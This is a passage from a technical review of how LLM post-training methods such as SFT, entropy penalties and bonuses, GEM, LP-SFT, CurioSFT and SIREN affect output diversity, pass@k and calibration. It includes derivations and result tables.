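Nobody can list every acceptable essay or proof, so for text, the loss of errors can only be roughly separated from the loss of acceptable outputs. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, sampled 16 outputs per prompt from versions of the seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model. They measured how far apart the outputs were in meaning, first for all outputs and then for the correct ones alone. On prompts with checkable formatting instructions, 83% of the lost diversity was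 also missing among correct outputs, so most of the lost variety consisted of acceptable outputs. The share was 57% to 64% in mathematics, 38% on MBPP and under 10% on HumanEval, where most of the lost variety consisted of errors. These shares are approximate because measuring diversity among correct outputs requires at least two per prompt, which excludes the problems a model solves least often.

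### What the measures miss

Researchers measure diversity in several ways, and each can miss a collapse that another detects.

| Measure | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | How widely the model spreads its probability | Whether the alternatives are correct, and whether they differ in more than wording |
| Self-BLEU | Overlap in short word sequences between samples (lower means more varied) | Different wordings of the same idea, which count as variety |
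| Distinct solutions | The number of samples that differ in meaning, method or program structure | Rare solutions that the samples happen not to include, and differences that the comparison method cannot detect |
| pass@k | Whether at least one of k samples is correct | The loss of any correct solution, as long as another one remains |

A model that solves every problem but repeats the same solution each time it is sampled on a given problem scores 100% on pass@k at every k, even though its diversity is zero. Pass@k can also rise because a model guesses more widely.

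Word-based and meaning-based measures of diversity can move in opposite directions. On story prompts, Karouzos and colleagues found that the fully trained reasoning version of Olmo 3 used far more varied word sequences than the base model (a score of 0.80 against 0.23), but its stories were much closer to each other in meaning (an average distance of 0.20 against 0.54). On the coding benchmark HumanEval, the sentence-level measure attributed almost none of the diversity loss to correct programs, but the reasoning model's correct programs were fairly similar in structure.

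### Narrowing from one demonstration

Cross-entropy lowers the logits of every alternative to the demonstrated token, so several passes over one solution per problem make the model less likely to write other correct solutions it could already produce. The effect on new problems depends on how the network generalises. If demonstrations vary across similar problems, the network can learn that variety even though each problem has only one demonstration.

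Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, attribute the narrowing to two causes. The model neglects patterns that are rare in the fine-tuning data, and it forgets alternatives it learned in pretraining. In *LP-SFT*, Wang and colleagues measured the forgetting token by token. They counted how many alternatives with a probability of at least 5% in the original model fell below 0.1% after fine-tuning on general instructions. With cross-entropy, 3.7% to 13.3% did, depending on the model, so most alternatives survived at the level of single tokens.

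The sources of the demonstrations also affect diversity. Developers trained the reasoning version of Olmo 3 on solutions from two related teacher models, and this SFT removed an average of 62% of the base model's diversity. They then fine-tuned that model on answers from a broader set of sources to make the instruction-following version. This second round of SFT restored a median of 40% of the lost diversity.

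Sha and colleagues varied the number of demonstrated answers. They fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model on board positions that a solver had analysed. One training set always gave the solver's first optimal move, and another gave all the optimal moves. Both sets had the same positions and number of examples. The single-move models became more accurate, but their entropy fell early in training, often before accuracy was high, and ended well below the ceiling. Models trained on all the optimal moves stayed closer to the ceiling and, when they also reasoned before moving, were about as accurate on the training positions as the single-move models.

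Part of the gap below the ceiling is a measurement artefact. Sha and colleagues estimated entropy from eight sampled moves per position, which caps the estimate at 3 bits and tends to underestimate smaller amounts. This sampling limit doesn't explain the near-zero entropy of the single-move models that reasoned first. But those models were accurately imitating their demonstrator, a solver that always gives its first optimal move and so has no variety either.

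### Too much diversity as well as too little

Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, judge a model's diversity by comparing it with the source of its training data. They define collision probability as the chance that two responses to the same prompt match, and the collision ratio $R$ as the model's collision probability divided by the source's. A ratio of 2 means the model has half as many effective choices as the source, and a ratio below 1 means it has more.

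Suppose a source chooses between two tokens evenly, so its collision probability is 0.5. If half of all training runs produce a 70/30 model and the other half a 30/70 model, the average is exactly right, but each model has a collision probability of 0.58 and an $R$ of 1.16. Random error in training therefore looks like collapse. An error in the average can have the opposite effect. If the source is split 90/10 and the model has only reached 60/40, its $R$ is 0.63. Skobelev and colleagues combine these effects in one formula:

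$$\mathbb{E}[R] = 1 + \frac{\text{variance} + \lVert b\rVert^2 + 2\,p\cdot b}{\sum_i p_i^2}$$

Here $p$ is the source's distribution and $b$ is the average model's distribution minus $p$. The variance and $\lVert b\rVert^2$ are never negative, but $p\cdot b$ can be negative, so limited data can leave a model with too little diversity or too much. They also prove that the gap between the two collision probabilities is at most the square root of the model's excess cross-entropy, which is how far its expected loss on new data exceeds the lowest possible loss. If the excess is 0.01, the gap is at most 0.1.

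They tested this by fine-tuning four small Gemma and Qwen models on answers to three large opinion surveys. Before training, three of the models had median ratios between 1.61 and 2.92. The fourth started closest to 1, but a small training set raised it to 2.22 on one survey. After training on more than about 3,000 examples, every model was within 10% of the correct ratio on every survey. On human solutions to programming problems, the two Qwen models started out too varied and the two Gemma models not varied enough, but all four moved closer to the human level.

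These results show that training with cross-entropy does not necessarily cause collapse, but they come from data that favour diversity. The surveys contain many people's answers to the same question, and the programming dataset has many accepted solutions per problem, whereas mathematics datasets typically have one. Matching the source's diversity also doesn't guarantee correctness, since the programming comparison included any model output that was valid Python, whether or not it solved the problem.

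### Two equally frequent tokens

More data bring a model trained on cross-entropy closer to the demonstrator's distribution. With an entropy penalty, that distribution may no longer be the one with the lowest loss. The simplest case has two correct tokens, such as "of" and "by" after "multiply both sides", that the demonstrations use equally often. If the model gives them probabilities $p$ and $1-p$, the expected loss is

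$$-\tfrac12\log p - \tfrac12\log(1-p) + \lambda H(p)$$

Let $s = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$ be the difference between the two logits. The derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to $s$ is $p - \tfrac12$, and that of the entropy is $-s\,p(1-p)$. At a minimum they cancel:

$$p - \tfrac12 = \lambda\, s\, p(1-p)$$

Substituting $p = 1/(1+e^{-s})$ turns this into

$$\sinh(s) = \lambda s$$

The even split, $s = 0$, always solves the equation. At that point the second derivative of the loss is $(1-\lambda)/4$, so the split is stable for $\lambda$ below 1. It is still the minimum at $\lambda = 1$, because $\sinh(s)$ exceeds $s$ for every positive $s$. When $\lambda$ exceeds 1, the even split becomes a maximum and two new minima appear, one favouring each token. Small differences in the starting model or the order of the data decide which minimum training reaches.

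The last column of the table shows the penalty's effect on an output with ten independent choices of this kind. Without the penalty, such an output has 1,024 equally likely wordings.

| λ | Split between the two tokens | Effective number of wordings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 50 / 50 | 1,024 |
| 1.5 | 84 / 16 | 88 |
| 2 | 90 / 10 | 27 |
| 4 | 96 / 4 | 4.8 |
| 8 | 98.5 / 1.5 | 2.1 |

Any positive $\lambda$ exaggerates an uneven split. If the demonstrations use one of two tokens 60% of the time, the model's split is 68/32 at $\lambda = 0.5$ and 82/18 at $\lambda = 1$.

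The best penalty strengths in Dhanakshirur and colleagues' experiments on GSM8K and MATH were far above 1. Accuracy on those benchmarks couldn't have revealed this kind of collapse, because the verifier accepts either of the two correct tokens.

The derivation assumes that training can adjust the logits freely and continues until it reaches a minimum. A real network shares its weights across contexts, and these experiments used fewer than 200 updates, so the actual splits may be much less extreme. The derivation also assumes that the network treats the contexts containing "of" and those containing "by" as the same. If the network can tell them apart, cross-entropy trains it to predict a different token for each, and there is no even split to preserve.

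### Repeated sampling

Losing a method can reduce a model's chance of finding a correct answer, whereas losing a wording does not. Suppose there are two methods, and each always solves the half of the problems on which the other fails. The demonstrator knows which method to use, so both appear equally often in the demonstrations, but the model can't predict which one a problem needs. The two-token result then applies to the token that begins the method.

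| λ | Split between methods | pass@1 | pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 50 / 50 | 50% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 90 / 10 | 50% | 83% |
| 8 | 98.5 / 1.5 | 50% | 57% |

Pass@1 doesn't change, because favouring one method helps on half of the problems and hurts equally on the other half. Dhanakshirur and colleagues measured only pass@1, leaving open whether the penalty still helps when a user takes a majority vote or picks the best of several samples.

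Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), another training objective that sharpens a model, provides indirect evidence. According to *Probability-Entropy Calibration* (2026), DFT multiplies the loss on each demonstrated token by the probability the model gives that token, and treats this weight as a constant when computing the gradient. This gives the same gradient as minimising $-p$, the loss that did well in Li, Qiu and colleagues' mathematics experiments.

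Wang and colleagues also compared DFT with cross-entropy in *LP-SFT*. The table shows results on 500 competition mathematics problems.

| Model and fine-tuning data | Cross-entropy, pass@1 | DFT, pass@1 | Cross-entropy, pass@16 | DFT, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, general instructions | 45.2% | 40.3% | 81.0% | 59.8% |
| Qwen3-14B, code | 47.4% | 65.3% | 82.2% | 78.8% |
| Qwen3-14B, mathematics | 64.5% | 48.3% | 90.8% | 76.6% |
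| Qwen2.5-72B, general instructions | 41.8% | 52.9% | 79.6% | 70.2% |

DFT had a lower pass@16 than cross-entropy in all 11 combinations of model and data, although its pass@1 was higher in three. Its pass@10 on two sets of programming problems was also lower in every combination. After DFT, about 70% of the original model's likely alternatives had dropped below 0.1% probability, many times the share under cross-entropy. All the mathematics samples used a temperature of 0.6, so a higher temperature might have recovered some of the lost pass@16.

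Like the entropy penalty, DFT favours tokens that the model already gives high probability, but it is a harsher test of how sharpening affects diversity. With two equally frequent tokens, DFT's expected gradient is zero at every split, so it doesn't correct the model if it drifts towards one of them. If one token is even slightly more common, the expected loss is lowest when that token has probability 1. An entropy penalty preserves an even split up to $\lambda = 1$ and never reduces the rarer token's probability to zero. But a strong entropy penalty can lower the probability of a demonstrated token, which DFT never does. The DFT models were also trained on tens of thousands of examples, compared with 1,000 or fewer for the entropy penalty. The DFT results therefore make it plausible that strong entropy penalties reduce pass@k, but they can't be used to estimate by how much.

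Majority voting is a less reliable sign of diversity. Karouzos and colleagues found that voting among 16 samples raised the base model's GSM8K accuracy by 24 points and the reasoning model's by only 0.4. They attribute the small gain to near-identical answers. But the reasoning model had little room to improve, since its accuracy was already 93% and no model solved more than 97% of the problems even with 16 attempts. HumanEval is a clearer case. The reasoning model solved more problems than the instruction-following version with one sample (87.7% to 81.2%) but fewer with 16 (95.7% to 98.2%).

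### Later reinforcement learning

GRPO learns nothing from a group of outputs that all pass or all fail, because their rewards are identical. In the two-method example, a group of eight samples has identical rewards 0.8% of the time with an even split, 42% at $\lambda = 2$, and 89% at $\lambda = 8$, even though average accuracy is 50% in all three cases.

In *SED-SFT*, Chen, Liu and Meng (2026) tested whether a sharpened model gains less from GRPO. They compared their method, which encourages diversity during SFT, with DFT and cross-entropy baselines, and averaged the scores over eight mathematics benchmarks.

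| Model | SFT loss | After SFT | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | Cross-entropy | 43.33% | 56.00% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | DFT | 54.24% | 55.36% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Cross-entropy | 22.25% | 35.65% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | DFT | 25.43% | 30.95% |

DFT was ahead of cross-entropy after SFT on both models and behind it after GRPO. The final difference on Qwen is small enough to be noise, and DFT may have gained little there because it was already close to what GRPO could reach. On Llama, DFT finished almost five points behind, and its samples had been more alike before GRPO, with a Self-BLEU of 51.3 versus 43.1 for cross-entropy.

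Too much ordinary SFT may have a similar effect. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) describes a model that was trained with SFT for 5.8 epochs before GRPO. Between steps 50 and 200 of GRPO, its token-level entropy fell from 0.013 to 0.005 nats, and its pass@10 fell from 0.527 to 0.176. The paper attributes this to near-identical samples, which left almost no gradient. That would explain a lack of progress better than a decline, and the paper attributes the decline itself to leftover optimiser momentum and weight decay.

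Reinforcement learning often lowers entropy by itself, and recent work offers several explanations, which are compatible with each other:

- **Likely tokens gain most.** *ENVS* (2026) summarises an analysis by Cui and colleagues, in which entropy falls because updates tend to favour tokens that are already likely. Cui and colleagues observed this tendency throughout training with four algorithms.
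- **Likely solutions gain most.** Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, prove a similar result for whole outputs. Among correct solutions, the model samples the likelier ones more often, and each update also raises them more.
- **Training continues on mastered tokens.** *UloRL* (2025) blames repeated updates on tokens in correct outputs that the model already predicts with high confidence. Leaving those tokens out made entropy rise instead of fall.
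- **Sampling noise accumulates.** Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, show that entropy can fall even if updates favour no output on average. If a 50/50 split moves at random to 60/40 or 40/60, its entropy drops either way. They saw entropy fall even when they penalised every sample, which should discourage likely outputs most.

A fall in entropy is not always a problem, because a model also becomes more certain as it learns to avoid errors. *Long-MDR* (2026), a paper on agents that carry out long research tasks, therefore counts a sustained fall as collapse only if the reward has also stopped improving. Reinforcement learning doesn't always reduce diversity much. Olmo 3 models that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning kept 93% of the base model's diversity on average, but solved only 50% to 61% of GSM8K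 problems on the first attempt.

Training can also fail while entropy rises. *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics* (2026) reports runs on two models and two datasets in which entropy rose sharply as the reward collapsed. Holding back updates that would have raised entropy a lot made training more stable, while holding back those that would have lowered it a lot made the collapse happen sooner.

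## Entropy bonuses and how they avoid unlikely tokens

Many researchers respond to diversity collapse by rewarding entropy during training, the opposite of what Dhanakshirur and colleagues do. Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues (2017), in *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions*, took the idea from reinforcement learning, where an entropy bonus encourages exploration, and applied it to supervised learning. With a bonus weight of $\gamma$, the loss is

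$$-\log \pi(y) - \gamma H(\pi)$$

Pereyra and colleagues call their entropy bonus a confidence penalty because it penalises peaked distributions. They wanted to reduce overfitting, and tested the bonus on image classification, language modelling and translation. They found that on handwritten digits, a network trained with dropout, which randomly switches off units, gave probabilities close to 0 or 1, while one trained with the bonus gave smoother distributions.

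Raising entropy is the same as moving towards a uniform distribution. *Learning While Staying Curious* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) includes a short proof that the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from $\pi$ to the uniform distribution equals $\log|V| - H(\pi)$. KL divergence is a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. The uniform distribution covers only ten classes for digits, but for a language model it covers the whole vocabulary, most of which makes no sense in any given context.

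### How a plain bonus feeds the tail

Suppose a context has one demonstrated token and training can set every logit freely. Cross-entropy pushes the logit of any other token $j$ down at a rate of $p_j$, and the bonus pushes it up at a rate of $-\gamma p_j(\log p_j + H)$. The two balance when

$$\log p_j = -H - \frac{1}{\gamma}$$

The right-hand side is the same for every $j$, so a good synonym ends up exactly as probable as a stray fragment of computer code. If the $n$ other tokens share a total probability of $\varepsilon$, substituting for $H$ gives

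$$(1-\varepsilon)\log\frac{n(1-\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon} = \frac{1}{\gamma}$$

For small $\varepsilon$, this is roughly $\varepsilon = n e^{-1/\gamma}$. The table solves the equation for the Qwen2.5 vocabulary, where $n$ is 151,935.

| Bonus weight γ | Probability of all other tokens | Chance of drawing at least one in 200 positions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.0002% | 0.04% |
| 0.05 | 0.03% | 6% |
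| 0.06 | 0.8% | 79% |
| 0.08 | 11% | almost 100% |
| 0.1 | 24% | almost 100% |

With ten classes, an entropy bonus with a weight of 0.1 would put only 0.04% of the probability on wrong classes, which helps explain why a bonus that is safe for a digit classifier can ruin a language model.

An entropy bonus favors spreading probability over unlikely tokens because there are so many of them. If a model is certain of one token, moving 1% of the probability to a single alternative adds 0.056 nats of entropy, while spreading that 1% over the rest of the vocabulary adds 0.175. The bonus also does little to preserve the alternatives worth keeping. With a weight of 0.1 and an entropy of 1 nat, it weakens the downward push on a token with probability 0.3 by only 2%.

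Real training may stop far from this balance, because both pushes on a rare token's logit shrink with its probability. But Li and colleagues did see the tail grow when they fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on general instructions with a bonus weight of 0.1, the best of three they tried. One otherwise fluent answer about Atlantis contained the fragments "FLICT", "_calendar" and "ython". When asked for a single-digit number, the model had a longer tail in its next-token distribution than a model trained with cross-entropy alone, and gave some nonsensical tokens noticeably more probability. These are single examples, and the stray tokens were much rarer than the 23% that the equation gives for Llama's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens.

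Wang, Gu and colleagues varied the bonus's weight when fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Small weights barely raised entropy, while weights of 0.08 or more made it explode and destabilised training. The jump occurs at about the weight the equation gives, although the equation describes a single context and their training set had 46,000 solutions. Even a weight of 0.06 brought no reliable gain. In their main comparison, the model trained with the bonus averaged 48.1% on six mathematics benchmarks and 50.4% on three general ones, compared with 48.5% and 51.3% for cross-entropy alone.

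### GEM's auxiliary distribution

GEM, Li and colleagues' alternative, changes how much each token gives up when the model learns a demonstrated one. At each position it works in three steps:

1. It takes the model's distribution $f$ and computes a sharper version, $q \propto f^{1/\beta}$. The main experiments use $\beta = 0.7$.
2. It lowers every token's logit in proportion to $q$, where cross-entropy would use $f$.
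3. It raises the demonstrated token's logit by 1, so that token's net change is one minus its own share of $q$.

The table uses the earlier example, in which the model gives four tokens probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and C is the demonstrated token. The last two columns give the direction and relative size of each logit's change.

| Token | Probability | Cross-entropy | GEM |
|---|---|---|---|
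| A | 0.4 | −0.40 | −0.46 |
| B | 0.3 | −0.30 | −0.31 |
| C (demonstrated) | 0.2 | +0.80 | +0.83 |
| D | 0.1 | −0.10 | −0.06 |

GEM never raises the logit of an undemonstrated token, so it does not push unlikely tokens up as a plain entropy bonus does. It does protect rare tokens more than likely ones. A token with probability one in a million would receive only about 0.5% of the downward push that cross-entropy gives it. GEM also slows down as the model becomes confident. If the demonstrated token has probability 0.99 and one rival has the rest, GEM's push is about a seventh of cross-entropy's. At $\beta = 1$ the two methods are identical. At $\beta = 0$, GEM lowers only the logit of the most likely token, and training stops once the demonstrated token is the most likely.

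When demonstrations vary, training converges to the point where $q$ equals the demonstrator's distribution $u$. The model's own distribution is then proportional to $u^\beta$, a tempered version of $u$. For example, a demonstrator who splits 90/10 between two tokens produces a model that splits 82/18. Tokens the demonstrator never uses get zero probability, so if the demonstrator uses only one token, the model gives that token all the probability.

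Li and colleagues prove that this equilibrium also minimises

$$\sum_y f(y)\log\frac{f(y)}{u(y)} - \Big(\frac{1}{\beta}-1\Big)H(f)$$

The sum is the reverse KL divergence, which is infinite if the model gives any probability to a token that the demonstrator never uses, so the model cannot benefit from raising its entropy with such tokens. Cross-entropy corresponds to the forward divergence, $\sum u\log(u/f)$, in which these tokens contribute nothing. Minimising the reverse divergence directly would require the value of $u$ for every token, but a training set contains only samples from $u$. Using $q$ avoids this requirement.

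The equilibrium is the demonstrator's distribution at temperature 1/0.7, or about 1.43. This is safer than sampling from an ordinary model at that temperature, because demonstrations contain no nonsense for the temperature to amplify. If $u$ did spread 1% of its probability evenly over a tail of unlikely tokens, this temperature would raise the tail's share to 59%.

On the same Llama model and instruction data, GEM raised token-level entropy from 0.42 with cross-entropy to 0.76. The chat win rate against GPT-4 was almost unchanged for a single response (24.5% to 24.9%) but rose from 47.3% to 50.4% for the best of 32. On HumanEval, pass@1 stayed at about 33%, while pass@100 rose from 75.5% to 82.5%.

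The decoding settings make these results hard to interpret. Sampling kept only the most likely tokens that together had 90% of the probability, which mostly hid any harm from unlikely tokens. The temperature was 0.6, which at GEM's equilibrium amounts to sampling from the demonstrator's distribution at a temperature of 0.6/0.7, or about 0.86. A cross-entropy model sampled at a higher temperature might therefore achieve some of the same gain in diversity, much as a lower temperature reproduces some of the entropy penalty's gain.

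### SED-SFT's mask

Chen and colleagues argue that GEM encourages variety in places where only one token is right, such as a digit in a calculation. Their method, SED-SFT, adds up the probabilities of the model's two most likely tokens at each position. If the total is high, there is little room for variety, and the method uses plain cross-entropy. This applies to about 70% of positions in the main setting. At the others, the method adds a term to the loss, $(p - \tfrac12)^2$, where $p$ is the demonstrated token's probability.

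They describe the term as pushing $p$ towards 0.5. At the weight of 1 that they use, it is too weak to do so. The derivative of the combined loss shows that the term multiplies every logit change from cross-entropy by

$$(1-p)(1+2p)$$

The factor is 1 at $p = 0.5$, 0.28 at $p = 0.9$ and 0.03 at $p = 0.99$, so SED-SFT keeps raising the demonstrated token's logit, but more slowly as $p$ approaches 1. It never raises another token's logit, so it doesn't shift probability to the tail of unlikely tokens either.

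The table extends their comparison of cross-entropy and DFT, giving average accuracy in per cent over eight mathematics benchmarks.

| SFT loss | Qwen after SFT | Qwen after GRPO | Llama after SFT | Llama after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 43.33 | 56.00 | 22.25 | 35.65 |
| GEM | 40.89 | 55.46 | 20.58 | 32.66 |
| SED-SFT without the mask | 42.24 | 56.60 | 21.48 | 35.10 |
| SED-SFT | 42.29 | 57.20 | 22.04 | 37.71 |

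GEM scored lower than cross-entropy on both models, before and after reinforcement learning. On Llama, GEM's samples were more varied than cross-entropy's (a Self-BLEU of 38.5 versus 43.1), but it scored three points lower after GRPO, so more varied samples alone did not lead to a better score. SED-SFT scored slightly below cross-entropy after SFT and above it after GRPO.

That lead depends on the mask's settings, and the headline result comes from the best of the six. On Llama, excluding 50% or 80% of positions instead of 70% gave a score of 35.7%, the same as cross-entropy. Excluding 20%, or using only the most likely token to choose positions, gave a lower score than cross-entropy.

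### CurioSFT's selective self-distillation

Wang, Gu and colleagues first tried applying a plain bonus only to the 20% of positions with the highest entropy, which raised the average on the three general benchmarks from 50.4% to 52.3%. They attribute the gain to less forgetting, since low-entropy positions often contain facts and numbers, while high-entropy ones contain words that steer the reasoning, such as "wait".

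Their full method, CurioSFT, trains the model to imitate a slightly more uncertain copy of itself:

1. A separate copy of the model, refreshed every five steps, computes its distribution and entropy $H$ at each position.
2. A formula sets how much entropy to add. The amount approaches 0.5 nats where $H$ is high, is 0.25 at $H = 1.2$, and is about 0.05 where the copy is nearly certain.
3. A search finds the temperature, between 1.1 and 1.5, that comes closest to adding that amount.
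4. The loss combines cross-entropy with a penalty on the squared difference between the log-probabilities from the model and from the heated copy.

CurioSFT proves that, of all distributions with at least the required entropy, the one produced by raising the temperature has the smallest KL divergence from the original. Raising the temperature also preserves the ranking of the tokens, so a nonsensical token can't overtake a good one, but it can still gain probability. If one token has a probability of 0.99 and the rest of the vocabulary shares 0.01 evenly, even the lowest temperature, 1.1, raises the rest's total share to 4.3%. CurioSFT therefore relies on the unlikely tokens having very little total probability to begin with, and on cross-entropy to reduce it again.

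The table shows entropy after SFT and average accuracy on the six mathematics benchmarks. PSFT limits how far each update can move the model.

| SFT method | Entropy after SFT | Accuracy after SFT | Accuracy after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.31 | 48.5% | 53.7% |
| DFT | 0.29 | 48.4% | 54.4% |
| PSFT | 0.32 | 50.3% | 56.8% |
| GEM | 0.66 | 49.3% | 56.2% |
| CurioSFT | 0.43 | 51.0% | 58.7% |

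Here GEM beats cross-entropy at both stages, but entropy does not predict the final score well. GEM had twice the entropy of PSFT but ended with a slightly lower score. PSFT ended three points ahead of cross-entropy with almost the same entropy. Replacing CurioSFT's adaptive temperature with a fixed temperature of 1.3 raised entropy slightly, to 0.45, but lowered accuracy after SFT to 49.8%.

After GRPO, CurioSFT's lead over cross-entropy was smaller on two other models, at 2.3 points for a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 2.0 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each CurioSFT training step took about 25% longer. Wang, Gu and colleagues acknowledge that the method may help less if the original model knows little about the task, because the model supplies its own alternatives.

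### LP-SFT's protected alternatives

Wang and colleagues' LP-SFT uses the model from before fine-tuning to decide which alternative tokens to protect. At each position, it takes that model's ten most likely tokens and removes the demonstrated one. It then rescales the remaining tokens' probabilities to sum to 1, both for the original model and for the model in training, and penalises the KL divergence between the two distributions.

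In the four-token example, A, B and D have original probabilities in the ratio 4:3:1. LP-SFT penalizes changes to this ratio but not to their total probability. If C rises to 0.92, A, B and D should ideally end up at 0.04, 0.03 and 0.01. Cross-entropy alone lowers the logits of the most likely alternatives fastest, which makes the ratio more even. The penalty has no direct effect on logits outside the ten, so it does not reward raising the probability of tokens in the tail.

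Both the removal and the rescaling matter. Suppose the original model gave three tokens equal probability, including the demonstrated one. With a penalty weight of 1, leaving the demonstrated token in the protected set would cap its probability at 67%, and skipping the rescaling would cap it at 60%. In an ablation on Qwen3-4B, omitting either step or both cut the average over nine scores from 58.8 to between 56.8 and 57.5. Extending the protected set to the whole vocabulary changed the average by only 0.2 points, because the original model gives the extra tokens almost no probability.

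The next table shows the same average, which covers mathematics, programming and general knowledge, after fine-tuning on general instructions.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Cross-entropy | GEM | LP-SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 57.7 | 53.3 | 52.2 | 58.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 66.8 | 57.3 | 57.5 | 63.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.4 | 33.2 | 33.3 | 33.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 63.5 | 54.0 | 49.0 | 63.8 |

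Fine-tuning with cross-entropy made all four models worse on these tests, and LP-SFT prevented most of that decline on the Qwen models. After LP-SFT on general instructions, 0.8% to 1.8% of the original model's likely alternatives fell below 0.1% probability, a smaller share than under cross-entropy. As with the entropy penalty, part of the gain may come from the model learning less from unhelpful demonstrations, since a term that ties the model to its earlier preferences limits what it can unlearn.

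On Llama, that tie hurt performance. The pretrained model solved only 8.6% of 500 competition problems with one sample. Fine-tuning on mathematics raised this to 31.7% with cross-entropy and 25.4% with LP-SFT. Pass@16 was also lower with LP-SFT (66.2% versus 70.0%). Protecting a model's high-probability alternatives is a disadvantage when most of them lead to wrong answers.

### The policy nucleus in reinforcement learning

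A plain entropy bonus is even harder to tune in reinforcement learning. In *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a bonus weight of 0.005, and entropy exploded by step 40. The distribution for the first token of an answer became nearly uniform, and the rest of the answer was mostly meaningless. A weight of 0.001 avoided the explosion but hardly slowed the usual fall in entropy.

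The threshold is probably lower than in SFT because no position has a demonstrated token to oppose the bonus. If all the samples for a problem receive the same reward, the bonus is the only influence left. Jiang and colleagues add that errors compound, since one meaningless token makes the next position more uncertain.

The SIREN method computes entropy only over the "policy nucleus", the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose total probability reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, the nucleus for "So long and thanks for" contains "all", "the" and "your", but not "that". SIREN rescales the nucleus probabilities to sum to 1 before measuring entropy, so moving probability into the tail doesn't increase the bonus. If one token's probability exceeds the threshold, the entropy is zero and the bonus has no effect.

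SIREN then selects the positions with the highest entropy in each answer and averages their entropy. It penalises the squared distance between this average and its value at the start of training, so the term acts as a bonus when entropy has fallen below that value and as a penalty when it has risen above it.

| Method | Majority vote | Single sample |
|---|---|---|
| No entropy term | 48.7% | 44.2% |
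| Plain bonus, weight 0.001 | 49.2% | 44.5% |
| SIREN | 54.6% | 46.1% |
| SIREN without the nucleus | 49.2% | 43.1% |
| SIREN without the choice of positions | 48.9% | 44.0% |
| SIREN without the starting-level target | 44.3% | 30.6% |
| Starting-level target only | 52.3% | 43.6% |

These are averages over five mathematics benchmarks. Removing the nucleus lowered the majority-voting score by more than five points, which suggests that excluding the tail helps. But the starting-level target alone scored higher in majority voting than the target combined with either of the other components, which is hard to explain if each helps independently. Two of the benchmarks have only 30 problems each, so SIREN's 6.6-point lead over the best competing method on each amounts to two problems. The target is clearly the most important component for stability, since entropy rose too far without it even at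 a weight of 0.0001.

### Whether bonuses and penalties conflict

Dhanakshirur and colleagues want to remove wrong outputs, while the researchers who reward entropy want to keep likely alternatives. One training objective could satisfy both groups if all the wrong outputs were unlikely and all the likely alternatives were acceptable.

Entropy can't express that objective. An even choice between two good wordings has an entropy of 0.69, and so does a distribution that gives 95.7% to one token and spreads 4.3% over the rest of the vocabulary, so an entropy penalty or bonus treats them the same. The formula that splits entropy into a head, a tail and the division between them suggests that it would be better to shrink the tail's total probability and leave the head's entropy alone. TS2's second loss term does roughly this.

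The results partly support this reconciliation. Every selective method scored higher in its own paper than the plain or unmasked bonus it was compared with, and final accuracy in the CurioSFT experiments did not follow total entropy. However, much of this evidence concerns which positions to regularise, and only SIREN's nucleus ablation isolates the effect of token choice.

GEM matched or beat cross-entropy on single samples in Li and colleagues' tests and in the CurioSFT tests, both of which cut off the tail during sampling. The LP-SFT comparison kept the full distribution for mathematics and mentions no cut-off for code. There, GEM had a lower pass@1 than cross-entropy in 32 of 33 comparisons on competition mathematics and two sets of programming problems, although its pass@10 on the programming problems was higher in 15 of 22. GEM also trailed in the tests by Chen and colleagues, who mention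 no cut-off either. These results would make sense if GEM leaves more probability on unlikely tokens. But the studies used different models, data and temperatures, and extra probability on fairly likely wrong tokens would produce a similar pattern. Sampling from the same GEM and cross-entropy models with and without a cut-off would show whether the extra probability is on unlikely tokens or on fairly likely wrong ones.

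Two facts don't fit this reconciliation. First, the entropy penalty improved accuracy under greedy decoding, which never picks a token from the tail, so its benefit can't come only from clearing the tail. Second, some likely alternatives are wrong, as the LP-SFT results on Llama suggest. If a model gives a plus sign and a minus sign a probability of 0.5 each and only the plus is right, a bonus keeps the minus sign likely, while a penalty favours whichever sign gets ahead. For such tokens the two approaches conflict, and which one does less harm depends on how often the model's first choice is right. None of the papers on these bonuses tests an entropy penalty on the same model and data.

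## Overconfidence and calibration

A model's confidence in its first choice should match how often that choice is right. When it does, the model is calibrated, so 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. If fewer are right, the model is overconfident.

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, define it in three steps: group answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps in proportion to bin size. Suppose a model answers 100 questions:

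| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50 | 45 | 90% | 0 points |
| 0.6 | 50 | 15 | 30% | 30 points |

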